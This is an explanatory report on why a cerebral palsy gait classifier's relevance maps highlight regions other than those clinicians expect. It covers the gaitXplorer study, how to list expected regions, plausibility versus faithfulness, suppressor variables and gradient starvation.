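# When a clinical classifier does not use the regions clinicians expect

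## The mismatch as clinicians first described it

A neural classifier is a computer program that learns from labelled examples to sort cases into categories. Training adjusts a large set of numerical weights until the program's outputs mostly match the labels, and nobody has to specify in advance which features of the input should count. In medicine, the input may be an image, such as an X-ray, or a time series, which is a measurement repeated over time, such as the angle of a knee during a step. The output is a diagnosis or a type of disorder. Because the weights of a trained classifier (a "model") are hard to interpret directly, researchers often add a relevance map, which shows how much each part of the input is estimated to contribute to the model's output. Some authors call it a saliency map or an attribution map.

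Clinicians who look at a relevance map already have views about the disease. The expected regions are the parts of the signal or image that they say should count towards a given diagnosis. The used regions are the parts whose content changes the trained model's output. A mismatch occurs when an expected region is not used, or when a used region is not expected. It may be harmless or an early sign that the model will fail on certain patients, and the map alone cannot show which.

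One of the clearest descriptions of the problem comes from research on walking in children with cerebral palsy, a group of neurological disorders that mostly result from brain lesions around the time of birth. Specialists examine these children in a gait laboratory, where cameras track reflective markers on the skin as the child walks and plates in the floor measure the forces under the feet. Software then calculates the angles of the pelvis, hip, knee and ankle in the sagittal (side view), frontal (front view) and transverse (top view) planes. The curve for each angle covers one gait cycle, from one contact of a foot with the ground to the next contact of the same foot, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. The foot is on the ground for roughly the first 60 per cent (the stance phase) and in the air for the rest (the swing phase).

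### The gaitXplorer study

A full gait report contains 58 such curves, and clinicians use them to choose treatment. Rind, Unglaube and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Visual Analytics in Clinical Gait Analysis*, presented a prototype called gaitXplorer that proposes a gait class for each affected leg and colours the patient's curves by relevance. The team came from the St. Pölten University of Applied Sciences and the Orthopaedic Hospital Vienna-Speising, both in Austria. Their data covered 257 children with 355 affected legs. All the children could walk independently, and each leg belonged to one of four recognised patterns, which Slijepčević (2024), in *Human Gait Analysis Machine Learning-Based Classification of Gait Disorders*, a doctoral thesis by one of the study's two first authors, describes as follows:

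- **True equinus:** the foot points downwards throughout stance, so that the child walks on the toes.
- **Jump gait:** the foot points downwards for part of stance, the knee and hip are bent, especially early in stance, and the pelvis tilts forward.
- **Apparent equinus:** the heel stays off the ground, but the ankle angle is in the normal range and the cause is excessive bending at the knee and hip.
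- **Crouch gait:** the ankle bends too far upwards throughout stance, and the knee and hip bend too much as well.

Each child's label came from an established set of rules rather than a clinician's overall impression. The rules compare the child's sagittal knee and ankle angles with those of healthy people walking at a similar speed. Because both angles help define the classes, a clinician has good reason to expect a model to use them.

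Rind and colleagues selected 14 signals from the full report that clinicians mainly focus on: 11 joint angles and the three components of the force between foot and floor. Each signal had 101 points, one for each per cent of the gait cycle from 0 to 100. The team averaged the recorded steps for each leg, rescaled every signal to a common range and joined the 14 signals end to end, so each leg became a row of 1,414 numbers. The classifier was a small convolutional neural network, which slides short filters along its input to detect local patterns. It had four filtering layers, another layer of 512 units and four outputs, one for each gait pattern.

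The designers made the relevance map with Grad-CAM, a common method that derives its scores from the network's last filtering layer. The interface sorted the scores into low, middle and high, and drew each stretch of a curve in a paler or stronger shade to match. The designers assumed three levels would give clinicians enough detail and be easier to compare than a continuous scale. The clinicians agreed that three were enough.

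### How two experts judged sixteen legs

Two gait experts from the hospital, one with more than 29 years of practical experience and the other with seven, tried the system. From the cases that the network had classified correctly, the researchers randomly drew eight patients, two for each gait pattern of the left leg. They did not tell the experts that the classifications were correct. Each expert independently inspected the coloured curves and judged whether the explanation for each leg looked plausible or suspicious. In three group video interviews of about an hour each, the experts discussed the interface, its place in clinical work and their trust in the classifications.

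The senior expert said he first read the curves from top to bottom, ignoring the colours, then decided on a gait pattern, and only then compared the relevance levels with his decision. He therefore judged each explanation by how well it agreed with a diagnosis he had already made. This kind of agreement, between a relevance map and what clinicians expect, is called plausibility. It is separate from faithfulness, which is the agreement between a relevance map and what the model uses.

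The experts found the explanation plausible for six legs and suspicious for eight. They disagreed about the remaining two, which belonged to the same child. Both experts thought the highlighted regions were reasonable, but one wanted more relevance in the sagittal knee angle. *Supplemental Material for Trustworthy Visual Analytics in Clinical Gait Analysis* (Rind, Slijepčević and colleagues, 2022) lists the gait pattern of every leg, and the verdicts were unevenly distributed across these patterns.

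| Gait pattern | Plausible | Suspicious | Divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| True equinus | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Jump gait | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Apparent equinus | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Crouch gait | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| All legs | 6 | 8 | 2 |

The effective samples are smaller than the number of legs, since two legs of one child are hardly independent cases. The five true equinus legs came from four children and the three jump gait legs from two. Even so, the experts were satisfied with none of the explanations for true equinus and all of those for jump gait, which suggests that the problem was with particular classes more than with the display as a whole.

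The experts became suspicious when relevance was lower than they expected, or when it was high where they saw nothing characteristic of the class. For example, crouch gait has a characteristic curve in the sagittal knee angle, but for one child whose legs were in that class, the curve had only low and middle relevance. Both problems often occurred in the same leg, but the experts complained more often about missing relevance, which also lowered their confidence in the model more. Rind and colleagues based this last point on the interviews and did not measure confidence on a scale, so the size of the difference is unknown.

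The relevance maps for legs with jump gait had much larger areas of high relevance than the maps for the other patterns. The two experts could see this plainly in the overview at the top of the screen, but it did not trouble them, even though a diffuse map might suggest an unfocused model. They seem to have minded far more when a map left out regions they expected than when it highlighted extra ones.

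### The case of true equinus

True equinus is an ankle pattern, and the experts regarded the sagittal ankle angle as the most important variable for recognising it. The maps gave that angle low relevance and placed high relevance elsewhere, though exactly where is a little uncertain. The results section of the 2022 paper reports the frontal knee angle as the highlighted region for one child with true equinus in both legs, while the discussion reports the sagittal hip and knee angles for the class in general. The later work in Slijepčević's thesis supports the second description, with relevance concentrated in the sagittal hip and knee angles during stance across all legs with true equinus.

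The model could recognise toe-walking without much help from the ankle because it had to choose between four patterns, and two of them share a downward-pointing foot. Slijepčević points out that the sagittal ankle curve in true equinus closely resembles the one in jump gait, so it does little to tell those two apart. The knee is more useful because in true equinus it tends to be straighter during stance than in the other patterns, and in some children it extends too far. According to Rind and colleagues, these differences at the knee were sufficient for classification.

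The explanation is reasonable, but it is inferred from the curves and the maps. The 2022 study did not test whether altering the ankle signal changed the predictions, so the ankle's low relevance is evidence, but not proof, that the model made little use of it. The authors wrote that the model "seemed" to use only a subset of the regions.

They also described the experts' expectation in general terms, as an assumption that the model would use every region in which one class differs from the others. They suggested that experience with group-difference maps, which show where two patient groups differ on average, may have encouraged this assumption.

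### Limits of the study, and what followed

Both experts were co-authors of the paper and had helped to conceive the system, which the authors acknowledge as a limitation. Their years of work with the research team may have made them more patient with its model than an outsider would be, or more alert to its faults. The table covers eight patients, so its proportions cannot be used as estimates for gait laboratories in general.

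The choice of cases matters more for anyone who wants to use the result. The sample held no misclassified cases, so it cannot show whether a suspicious map is a sign of a wrong answer. It does show that experts can distrust the explanation for a correct classification. The researchers had selected the sample by the left legs, and the network classified all eight of these correctly, but the experts distrusted the explanations for four of them. It remains unknown whether some of the network's mistakes would have come with plausible maps that made them look right.

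The same group published a larger study in 2023, which Slijepčević reprints. It covered 302 patients and 375 affected legs, compared several kinds of model and reported the same discrepancy, again with true equinus as the example. The larger sample strengthens the evidence about the model, since the relevance pattern for true equinus is now based on 129 legs. It adds little evidence about clinicians, because the same two experts were among the authors and the study contains no patient-by-patient ratings.

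No larger study appears to have repeated the ratings with independent clinicians. *Explainable artificial intelligence for gait analysis* (Xiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found 31 eligible journal articles published up to October 2024. Only one reported how accurately its explanations of individual predictions represented the model's decision logic. The reviewers urged clinicians to help evaluate these tools. So far, the gait literature provides a well-described example of mismatch but very little information about how common it is or how often it matters.

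### Four combinations, and the order of work

Parts of an input differ in whether clinicians expect the classifier to use them and whether it does. The gait studies give examples of most of the four combinations, though relevance maps are the only evidence here of what the classifier used.

| | The model uses the region | The model does not use the region |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinicians expect the region** | Agreement. Example: the sagittal ankle angle during stance in crouch gait, in the 2023 study. | Mismatch. Example: the sagittal ankle angle in true equinus. |
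| **Clinicians do not expect the region** | Mismatch. Example: the sagittal knee angle during the swing phase, in the 2023 study. | Agreement that the region does not count. |

When a model ignores a region that clinicians expect it to use, the region may be redundant, meaning that it differs between the classes but adds no information once the other regions are known. Ignoring a redundant region does not make the model's predictions worse, at least among patients like those in the training data. The ignored region may also carry information that the model should have used. When a model uses a region that clinicians do not expect, the region may be a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease, such as a difference in walking speed or a misplaced marker. It may also be a real sign of the disease that clinicians have not yet learned to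 look for.

A relevance map that matches clinicians' expectations also warrants some caution. The model can use an expected region in a way no clinician would endorse, and the map can misrepresent how the model works.

The order in which a team handles a mismatch makes a difference, because each step depends on the ones before it. There is little sense in retraining a model to correct a fault that exists only in the relevance map, or in debating a map when nobody has recorded what the clinicians expected to see. A workable sequence is:

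1. **Record the expectations.** Clinicians state which regions should count for each diagnosis, and why, before they see any relevance map.
2. **Check the relevance map.** Developers test whether the map is faithful, for instance by changing a region and observing whether the output changes.
3. **Test whether an ignored region matters.** The most informative cases are discordant patients, who show the expected sign but not the sign the model uses, or the reverse.
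4. **Judge any unexpected region.** Clinicians and developers together look for evidence that it is a shortcut or a genuine sign.
5. **Decide whether to retrain.** Making a model use the expected regions is worthwhile if the earlier steps have found a risk to patients that retraining could reduce.
6. **Show the result in clinical decision support.** Clinicians who receive the model's suggestion need to know which regions it uses, which expected regions it leaves out, and what the tests found about the difference.

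## Recording what clinicians expect, and why they expect it

Clinicians need to record their expectations before they see a relevance map, because the map can change what they remember expecting. In the gaitXplorer study, the senior expert settled on a gait pattern before he looked at the relevance colours, but Rind and colleagues did not collect a list of expected regions in advance. For one child with true equinus, they called the frontal knee angle an expected region, although the usual descriptions of true equinus concern only the side view. A list made beforehand would have shown whether the experts expected that region.

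### Where the expectation comes from

Medical training probably contributes to the belief that a model will use every region that distinguishes a class. Students learn a diagnosis as a list of signs and later look for all of them. Papageorgiou, Everaert and colleagues (2025), in *The Gait Pattern Classification System for Children with Spastic Cerebral Palsy (GaP-CP)*, tested such lists on 270 children. Their system has seven patterns, including the four in the gaitXplorer study. The original rules for true equinus list signs at four places: the pelvis is in its normal range or tilts forward, the hip and knee extend fully, and the foot points down during stance.

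The rules gave every sign equal weight, whether it was part of the main problem or the body's compensation for it. In the dropfoot pattern, for example, the main problem is that the foot does not lift properly as the leg swings forward. Some children compensate by bending the hip more to clear the ground, but others do not. Giving both signs equal weight encourages clinicians to expect both in every case.

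Other descriptions rank the signs. The widely used scheme of Rodda and colleagues relies mainly on the position of the foot, then on the ankle and knee, and last on the hip and pelvis, according to *Feasibility and usefulness of video-based markerless two-dimensional automated gait analysis*. In true equinus, the downward-pointing foot is the dominant sign. Clinicians who learned this ranking would be troubled by a relevance map that gives the ankle little weight.

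People also tend to take a plausible explanation as a sign that its conclusion is probably true. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023) call this the validity assumption in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (XAI stands for explainable artificial intelligence). A doctor gives reasons for a diagnosis as evidence that it is right, so a colleague will wonder why a major sign is missing from them. But a relevance map does not show that the regions it highlights were good grounds for a diagnosis.

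Some developers share the clinicians' expectation. In *On the Explanation of Machine Learning Predictions in Clinical Gait Analysis*, Slijepcevic, Horst and colleagues (2020) wrote that an explanation should highlight all the relevant signal regions associated with a gait disorder. They evaluated their relevance maps partly by comparing them with group-difference maps, which Rind and colleagues later suggested might have fostered the expectation. All these accounts of where the expectation comes from are plausible, but nobody appears to have tested them, for instance by comparing clinicians who often use group-difference maps with clinicians who do not.

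### How a group-difference map works

Gait researchers usually make group-difference maps with statistical parametric mapping, a method that compares whole curves. The older approach was to test only a few points chosen in advance, such as the peak knee angle. *Associations Between Maximal Passive Knee Extension and Sagittal Plane Kinematic Patterns* points out that this approach can miss differences elsewhere and favours the measurements that already interest the researchers.

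Nieuwenhuys, Papageorgiou and colleagues (2017), in *Statistical Parametric Mapping to Identify Differences between Consensus-Based Joint Patterns during Gait*, used the method to check 49 joint movement patterns that a panel of experts had defined. They compared 1,719 recordings from 356 children with cerebral palsy with 154 recordings from 56 typically developing children. Each curve had 51 points, one for every 2 per cent of its length. The analysis went as follows:

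1. **Calculate a t-value at every point.** The t-value is the difference between the two group averages, divided by the uncertainty in that difference. At point q it is t(q) = [mean A(q) − mean B(q)] ÷ [s(q) × √(1/nA + 1/nB)], where s is the typical spread within the groups and nA and nB are the numbers of curves.
2. **Set one threshold for the whole curve.** If 51 independent points each had a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be about 40 per cent. Points on a curve are not independent, since a knee angle changes little from one moment to the next. A branch of mathematics called random field theory takes this smoothness into account. It gives the threshold that equally smooth random curves would cross, at any point, in only 1 per cent of experiments.
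3. **Mark the stretches above the threshold.** Each continuous stretch is a cluster, with its own probability of arising by chance. When the team compared normal hip movement with a pattern in which the hip does not extend enough, the clusters covered 0–12, 20–71 and 76–86 per cent of the gait cycle.
4. **Check the size of the difference.** The team treated a difference as relevant only if the average curves were at least 3 degrees apart, because smaller gaps could come from measurement error.

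The abnormal patterns differed from typical gait over 91 per cent of the curve on average. Clinicians used to plots that mark these differences have therefore often seen nearly the whole curve marked, so a relevance map that highlights only a few stretches may look incomplete to them.

A group-difference map shows where group averages differ, but a classifier has to assign an individual patient to a class. Suppose that two groups of 200 patients differ at some point by half the standard deviation within each group. The t-value is 5, which is strong evidence of a difference, but if the values are normally distributed, the best possible cut-off at that point would classify only about 60 per cent of patients correctly. With enough data, even trivial differences become statistically significant. Nieuwenhuys and colleagues' raters classed 11 groups as having no or minor deviations, yet ten of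 these groups still differed from typical gait, mostly by 3 degrees or less.

The map also does not show whether one region adds information beyond what another provides. If the hip and knee angles carry the same information about the class, the map marks both, but a classifier may need only one. Papageorgiou and colleagues first tested the joints together, accounting for the correlations between them. They then tested each joint separately to locate the differences, but those separate tests cannot show whether a joint is redundant.

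The choice of comparison group matters too. In the 17 children with true equinus, Papageorgiou and colleagues found that the foot pointed down more than in typical gait for about 40 per cent of the gait cycle. Their table of deviations lists none at the knee for this pattern, although they report some difference at every joint in the text. A straight knee during stance is close to normal, so it stands out much more beside the other three patterns in the gaitXplorer study than beside healthy walking.

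### How many signs experts use

Experts may use fewer regions themselves than they expect the model to use. The psychologist James Shanteau argued in 1992 that experts often base their judgements on surprisingly little information, and differ from novices mainly in knowing which information is relevant. If that holds for gait specialists, relying on a few regions does not in itself make a model unusual, and the important question is whether those regions are relevant.

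Judgement analysis is a way to find out which signs a clinician relies on. The clinician judges many cases in which the signs vary, and a statistical model then estimates how strongly each sign affected the judgements. In *Using the method of judgement analysis to address variations in diagnostic decision making*, Hancock, Mason and Murphy (2012) gave 45 patient scenarios to eight hospital doctors, who decided whether to suspect heart failure in each. The analysis identified which factors mattered to their decisions. Junior doctors and consultants tended to use the information in similar ways.

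The weight a clinician gives one sign may also depend on the other signs. Slovic (1968), in *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, asked two stockbrokers to rate the growth potential of stocks from 11 factors, and found that both relied substantially on combinations of factors. A gait specialist may likewise give the ankle a different weight when the knee is bent. A plain list of regions cannot record this, so clinicians need to be able to add conditions.

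Researchers often organise such results with the lens model, which *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information* applies to nurses. For each sign, the lens model describes how closely the sign follows the patient's true condition and how closely the clinician's judgements follow the sign. In gait analysis, a team could add the classifier's use of the same sign and compare all three. The team would need to interpret the estimates with care, because the joints of a leg move together. If the hip and knee bend together in every case, no analysis of the clinician's answers can show which one guided the decision.

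None of these studies concerned gait, so they are not evidence of how many regions a gait specialist uses. The rules behind the gaitXplorer labels are more direct evidence of what the task requires. They use only the ankle and knee angles, and only in mid-stance, so clinicians already accept a classification that depends on two of the 14 signals and a small part of the gait cycle.

There is even less evidence on whether clinicians would mark the same regions. No published study appears to have measured this for gait curves. The nearest figure comes from Papageorgiou and colleagues, whose rater had classified 196 gait recordings twice for an earlier study. Cohen's kappa between the two rounds was 0.76 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 0.87), where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This measures how consistently one person named a pattern, which is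 an easier test than whether two people would choose the same regions. The two gaitXplorer experts gave the same verdict on 14 of 16 legs, but they were judging finished maps.

### Drawing up the list

There seems to be no published protocol for listing expected regions, but the studies above suggest a workable procedure:

1. **State the choice that the model faces.** Clinicians need to know which classes it distinguishes and which signals it receives. "What is characteristic of true equinus?" and "What separates true equinus from jump gait?" can have different answers.
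2. **Divide the input into regions.** For the 14 gaitXplorer signals, a simple division gives 25 regions: stance and swing for each of the 11 joint angles, and stance alone for the three force signals, since there is no force while the foot is in the air. Clinicians can narrow a region to part of a phase.
3. **Have each clinician mark every region alone, before seeing any relevance map.** A region is *required* if the clinician would not make the diagnosis without the sign, *supporting* if the sign adds confidence but may be absent, and *irrelevant* if it should not affect the diagnosis. The clinician adds the direction of the change, a short reason and any condition.
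4. **Try the list on real cases.** The clinicians diagnose a set of patients without the model's help and note which regions decided each case. If a "required" region almost never appears in these notes, the clinician should reconsider the mark.
5. **Measure agreement, then discuss the differences.** The team keeps the original lists as well as any agreed version, so that later readers can see which expectations were shared and which belonged to one person.

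Percentage agreement can overstate how well clinicians agree, because they will probably mark most regions as irrelevant. Suppose two clinicians each mark four of the 25 regions as required or supporting, and only two of their choices match. They agree on 21 regions, or 84 per cent, but 19 of those are regions they both consider irrelevant. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.40.

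For true equinus, a list based on the published rules and on Papageorgiou and colleagues' measurements might include these entries:

| Region | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sagittal ankle angle, stance | Required | The foot points down. This helps to rule out apparent equinus and crouch gait, but not jump gait. |
| Sagittal knee angle, stance | Required | The knee is straight. This helps to rule out the other three patterns. |
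| Sagittal hip angle, late stance | Supporting | The original rules call for full extension, but the 17 children extended the hip less than typical children. |
| Sagittal pelvis angle, whole cycle | Irrelevant | A normal position and a forward tilt are both possible, as they are in the other three patterns. |
| Frontal hip and pelvis angles, whole cycle | Irrelevant | The 17 children showed no deviation from typical gait. |
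| Transverse hip angle, whole cycle | Irrelevant | Inward rotation is common in several patterns. |

Clinicians could reasonably dispute some of these marks. For example, one might mark the knee as supporting rather than required because the foot position is the dominant sign. The list still helps describe the gaitXplorer mismatch more precisely. The maps for true equinus showed high relevance at one required region, the knee, and low relevance at the other, the ankle. The high relevance at the hip falls partly on a supporting region. The low relevance at the ankle still needs investigation, including whether it causes problems if the model neglects that region.

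"Required" describes the clinician's reasoning. It does not by itself mean that the model must use the region, because a model might reach the same diagnosis safely in another way. Only tests on patients can show whether it does.

### Whether the list can grade an explanation

A list of the regions clinicians expect can be used to score relevance maps for plausibility, meaning how well they match those expectations. A common measure is intersection over union, which is the area that both the clinician and the map mark, divided by the area that either of them marks. Jin and colleagues recommend against using plausibility to evaluate or improve explanation methods. They cite a review of papers that proposed new explanation methods, in which plausibility was the most common criterion, measured in 68 of the 181 papers with a numerical evaluation.

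They mainly argue that a relevance map should be judged against the model's decision process, which may differ from a clinician's. Suppose clinicians expect the model to use four regions of equal size, but it uses only one. If maps are scored by their overlap with the expected regions, an accurate map scores 0.25, while a false map that highlights all four scores 1. A team that chose its explanation method by this score would choose the one that produced the false map, and would not learn that the model ignores three of the regions.

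Jin and colleagues also worry that plausible maps persuade people to accept wrong answers. They reanalysed a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each graded brain tumours on 25 scans, first alone and then with a model's suggestion and a relevance map. The surgeons rated how closely each map matched their clinical judgement, from 0 to 10. The average rating was 6.45 for the 649 final decisions that agreed with the model and 3.82 for the 95 that did not. Ratings and agreement were clearly linked, but it is unclear whether plausible maps led surgeons to agree. A surgeon who already agreed with the model may have rated its map higher for that reason, and the researchers' adjustment for the difficulty of each scan does not rule this out.

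A mathematical argument supports the same concern. Suppose a clinician accepts the model's answer when the map looks plausible and otherwise relies on an independent judgement. Plausible maps then help only if they are more common when the model is right. If plausibility is unrelated to whether the model is right, the pair's accuracy is a weighted average of their separate accuracies, so it cannot exceed the better one. Suppose instead that the clinician accepts 90 per cent of the model's correct answers but only 50 per cent of its wrong ones. If each is right 80 per cent of the time on their own, with unrelated errors, their joint accuracy rises to about 86 per cent.

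There is only weak evidence that a model's prediction is more likely to be correct when its explanation is plausible, meaning that it highlights the regions clinicians expect. Jin and colleagues report that their earlier work on two medical imaging tasks found no significant difference in plausibility between correct and incorrect predictions. In another study, on brain tumours, they found correlations of only about 0.3 to 0.4 between plausibility and the quality of the model's decision. When they compared 16 explanation methods, those with higher average plausibility also produced more plausible maps for wrong answers. The methods also differed in faithfulness, or how accurately they reflect what the model used, so the comparison does not show whether the same would happen if all the methods were faithful.

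Four researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration take a more favourable view of plausibility. In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) propose assessing explanations for consistency, plausibility, fidelity (their word for faithfulness) and usefulness, in that order. Their framework is a research proposal and sets no pass marks. They suggest plausibility could be measured at several levels, with a lesion as the most direct standard and the surrounding anatomy as context. This resembles the division into required and supporting regions.

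The researchers tried the first three measures with two explanation methods on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained a lesion. One method did better on both plausibility and fidelity, so the trial did not show what to do when the two conflict. The researchers also knew exactly where each lesion was. Gait curves have no such exact location, because a disorder can alter several joints for most of the cycle. The trial shows that a team can measure plausibility and fidelity separately, but it did not test whether plausible maps help clinicians.

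The two positions overlap. Jin and colleagues accept plausibility as an intermediate measure, for example to study whether clinicians can use maps to spot errors, and Lago and colleagues agree that a plausible map can mislead. In practice, they disagree about whether a map should fail because it looks wrong to experts. Lago and colleagues propose that an explanation method should have to pass the plausibility test before clinicians try it, and say that a method that fails may lack meaningful insight regardless of its connection to the model.

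Their own example counts against this rule. They describe a flawed classifier that uses the image background to separate sick patients from healthy ones. An accurate map of that classifier would score badly for plausibility but would reveal the flaw. A team investigating a mismatch should therefore compare the map with the list region by region, and treat a poor match as a reason to test the map and the model further.

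## Why a trained classifier uses only some of the distinguishing regions

In a problem with only two regions, we can find the best possible classifier with simple arithmetic. This makes it the easiest case for checking whether a classifier loses anything by ignoring a region clinicians expect it to use.

### A region that differs but adds nothing

Suppose two groups of patients differ in two regions of a signal, A and B, and each region is summarized by a single number, such as the average knee angle during stance. The group averages are 2.0 standard deviations apart in A and 1.6 apart in B. Within each group the two regions have a correlation of 0.8, so a patient with a high value in A usually has a high value in B too. The values follow a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups.

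A linear classifier multiplies each value by a weight and adds the results. To find the best weights, a statistician multiplies the inverse of the covariance matrix, which describes how the regions vary together within a group, by the differences between the group averages. For two regions with differences dA and dB and correlation r, this gives:

- weight of A = (dA − r × dB) ÷ (1 − r²) = (2.0 − 0.8 × 1.6) ÷ 0.36 = 2.0
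- weight of B = (dB − r × dA) ÷ (1 − r²) = (1.6 − 0.8 × 2.0) ÷ 0.36 = 0

The best classifier does not use B. Under these assumptions, a neural network could not do better, because the best boundary between the groups is a straight line.

The AUC (area under the curve) is a common measure of how well a score separates two groups. It is the probability that a random patient from the second group scores higher than a random patient from the first, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The AUC is 0.92 with A alone and stays at 0.92 when B is added. Yet B is a good sign of the disease on its own, with an AUC of 0.87. With 50 patients in each group, the expected t-value is 10 for A and 8 for B, so a group-difference map would clearly mark B too.

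B adds nothing because the groups differ in B by exactly as much as its correlation with A predicts. Within each group, B rises by 0.8 on average when A rises by 1. The groups differ by 2.0 in A, so the predicted difference in B is 0.8 × 2.0 = 1.6, which is the full difference between them. Patients with the same value in A therefore have the same average value in B in both groups, so B cannot help to tell the groups apart once A is known.

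B contributes more as the correlation weakens. At a correlation of 0.5, the two regions together reach an AUC of 0.93, and with no correlation they reach 0.96. *Optimizing the diagnostic power with gastric emptying scintigraphy at multiple time points*, which combines repeated measurements of how fast the stomach empties, reports a similar pattern in simulations, where the gain from combining measurements shrinks once their correlation reaches about 0.7. Gait signals are probably quite redundant, since the joints of a leg move together and the three force components describe a single push against the floor.

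In real data, the weight of a redundant region would rarely be exactly zero and would vary slightly between patient samples. If B no longer matches A in a new group of patients, the calculation doesn't apply to them.

### A region that does not differ but helps

Suppose the groups no longer differ in B, but the rest of the example stays the same, including the correlation of 0.8 within each group. B's weight becomes (0 − 0.8 × 2.0) ÷ 0.36, or about −4.4, and A's weight rises to 5.6. The AUC increases from 0.92 to 0.99.

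| | B differs by 1.6 | B does not differ |
|---|---|---|
| Expected t-values, 50 patients per group | A 10, B 8 | A 10, B 0 |
| Best weights | A 2.0, B 0 | A 5.6, B −4.4 |
| AUC with A alone | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| AUC with both regions | 0.92 | 0.99 |

An example with one patient shows how a region with no group difference can help so much. Suppose the first group averages 0 in both regions, and the second group averages 2 in A and 0 in B. A patient with a value of 1 in A is halfway between the groups, so A alone does not distinguish them. If the patient also has a value of 1 in B, the relevant comparison is with people who have that same B value. Those in the first group average 0.8 in A and those in the second average 2.8, with a standard deviation of 0.6 around each average. The patient is therefore close to the first group's average and three standard deviations from the second's. The value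 in B indicates how much of the value in A is ordinary variation between people, and the negative weight on B subtracts that variation.

Statisticians call a variable a suppressor if it is not associated with the diagnosis but improves predictions by removing irrelevant variation from a variable that is. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure changes with age, a model may need the patient's age to determine whether a reading is high. In gait analysis, a region that mainly reflects walking speed could also be a suppressor, provided the classes walk at similar speeds.

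The best model therefore does not necessarily use exactly the regions that differ. It may leave out a region with a t-value of 8 and put a large weight on one with a t-value of 0. A clinician who sees the second region on a relevance map but finds nothing characteristic of the disease there may conclude that the model has learned something spurious. Haufe and colleagues warn that suppressors often conflict with experts' expectations, and that experts therefore cannot simply use such maps to confirm or reject a model.

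Most common relevance methods highlight suppressors. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived formulas for a two-variable problem of the same form as the second example, and found that most of the methods they studied gave the suppressor some importance. One exception was the activation pattern, which replaces each input's weight with the covariance between that input and the model's output, and gave the suppressor a score of zero.

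For the best linear classifier, the activation pattern is always proportional to the differences between the group averages. In the first version of the two-region example, its values for A and B would be in the ratio 2.0 to 1.6, although the classifier ignores B. The pattern is useful for finding regions associated with the disease, but a team that wants to know which regions a model uses would get something very close to a group-difference map.

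Suppressors also make it harder to say what a model "uses". In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, the first input is the true answer minus some noise, and the second input is the noise. The best model adds the two and recovers the answer exactly, so its output is unrelated to the noise. But editing only the second input would change the output. If a model uses a region whenever changing that region's content changes the output, then this model uses the second input, even though that input carries no information about the answer.

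### Neglect that training causes

So far this report has assumed that the classifier has the best possible weights. A real network gets its weights through training, in many small steps that each reduce the errors on the training examples, and the final weights may leave some useful information unused.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gives an extreme demonstration. It defines a feature as simple if a boundary made of few straight pieces is enough to separate the classes with it. In one of its datasets, each image joined a handwritten 0 with a photograph of a car, or a handwritten 1 with a photograph of a truck. Either half is enough to identify the class, but the digit is much simpler. To find out which half a trained network relied on, the researchers replaced one half with the same half of a randomly chosen image. Randomising the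 digits reduced the network's performance to chance, while randomising the photographs hardly changed it.

Ignoring the photographs could be harmless, since the digits were sufficient for classification. Shah and colleagues therefore built artificial data in which the simple feature was less reliable than the complex ones. A straight boundary on the simple feature could classify at most 95 per cent of cases correctly, while the complex features allowed 100 per cent. The networks still relied on the simple feature alone, which made them less accurate even on new data of the same kind.

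These datasets are designed to exaggerate the effect, and later work has qualified the result. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits the images of digits and vehicles and reports networks that do use the vehicle photographs. Training does tend to favor simple features, but networks need not ignore the complex ones entirely.

*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (Şirin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines real-image tasks in which fine texture matters more than overall shape, including classifying microscope images of bowel tissue into 14 types. The researchers split each image mathematically into components, from gradual changes in brightness across the whole picture to the finest detail. The networks based most of their decisions on a few of the broadest components, which mainly reflect shading and camera effects. When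 the researchers deleted some of those components from all the images and trained new networks, accuracy improved in every texture-based task, by up to 10 per cent.

That improvement is strong evidence of neglect caused by training. Deleting information cannot help a classifier that already makes the best use of it, so the original networks must have been using the finer detail poorly. In the two-region example, by contrast, removing A would lower the AUC from 0.92 to 0.87. But the components in this study are spread across the whole image, so a relevance map that marks areas of tissue might not have revealed the problem.

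### How one region can stop another from being learned

Gradient starvation explains part of this neglect. In each training step, the gradient determines how far and in which direction each weight moves. With cross-entropy, the usual loss function for classification, an example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to 1 minus the probability the network gives to the correct class. With two classes, that probability starts at about 0.5, so the factor is also about 0.5. Once the network has learned one strong region well enough to give the correct class a probability of 0.993, the factor is 0.007, about 70 times smaller. The example then provides almost no training signal for learning its other regions, even if they could be useful.

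*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with points on a plane that belong to two classes. In one arrangement, no straight line could separate the classes, and a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and the vertical position. After a slight shift in the points, a straight line could just separate the classes, and the network used only the horizontal position. Neither longer training nor several standard adjustments to the training made it use the vertical position again.

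They also defined the effect precisely. One feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the network's final response to the second. They proved that this must happen when two features of unequal strength occur together in the training examples, at least in a simplified network with two classes. They note that starvation can be beneficial, because it can also stop a network from learning weak features that are only accidents of the training sample.

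How often a sign occurs also affects whether a classifier uses it. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation and described how the most frequent features within a class slow the learning of rarer ones. Many clinical signs are rarer features. For example, a network would see the extra hip bending of the dropfoot pattern in only part of the class, usually alongside the foot sign that everyone in the class shares.

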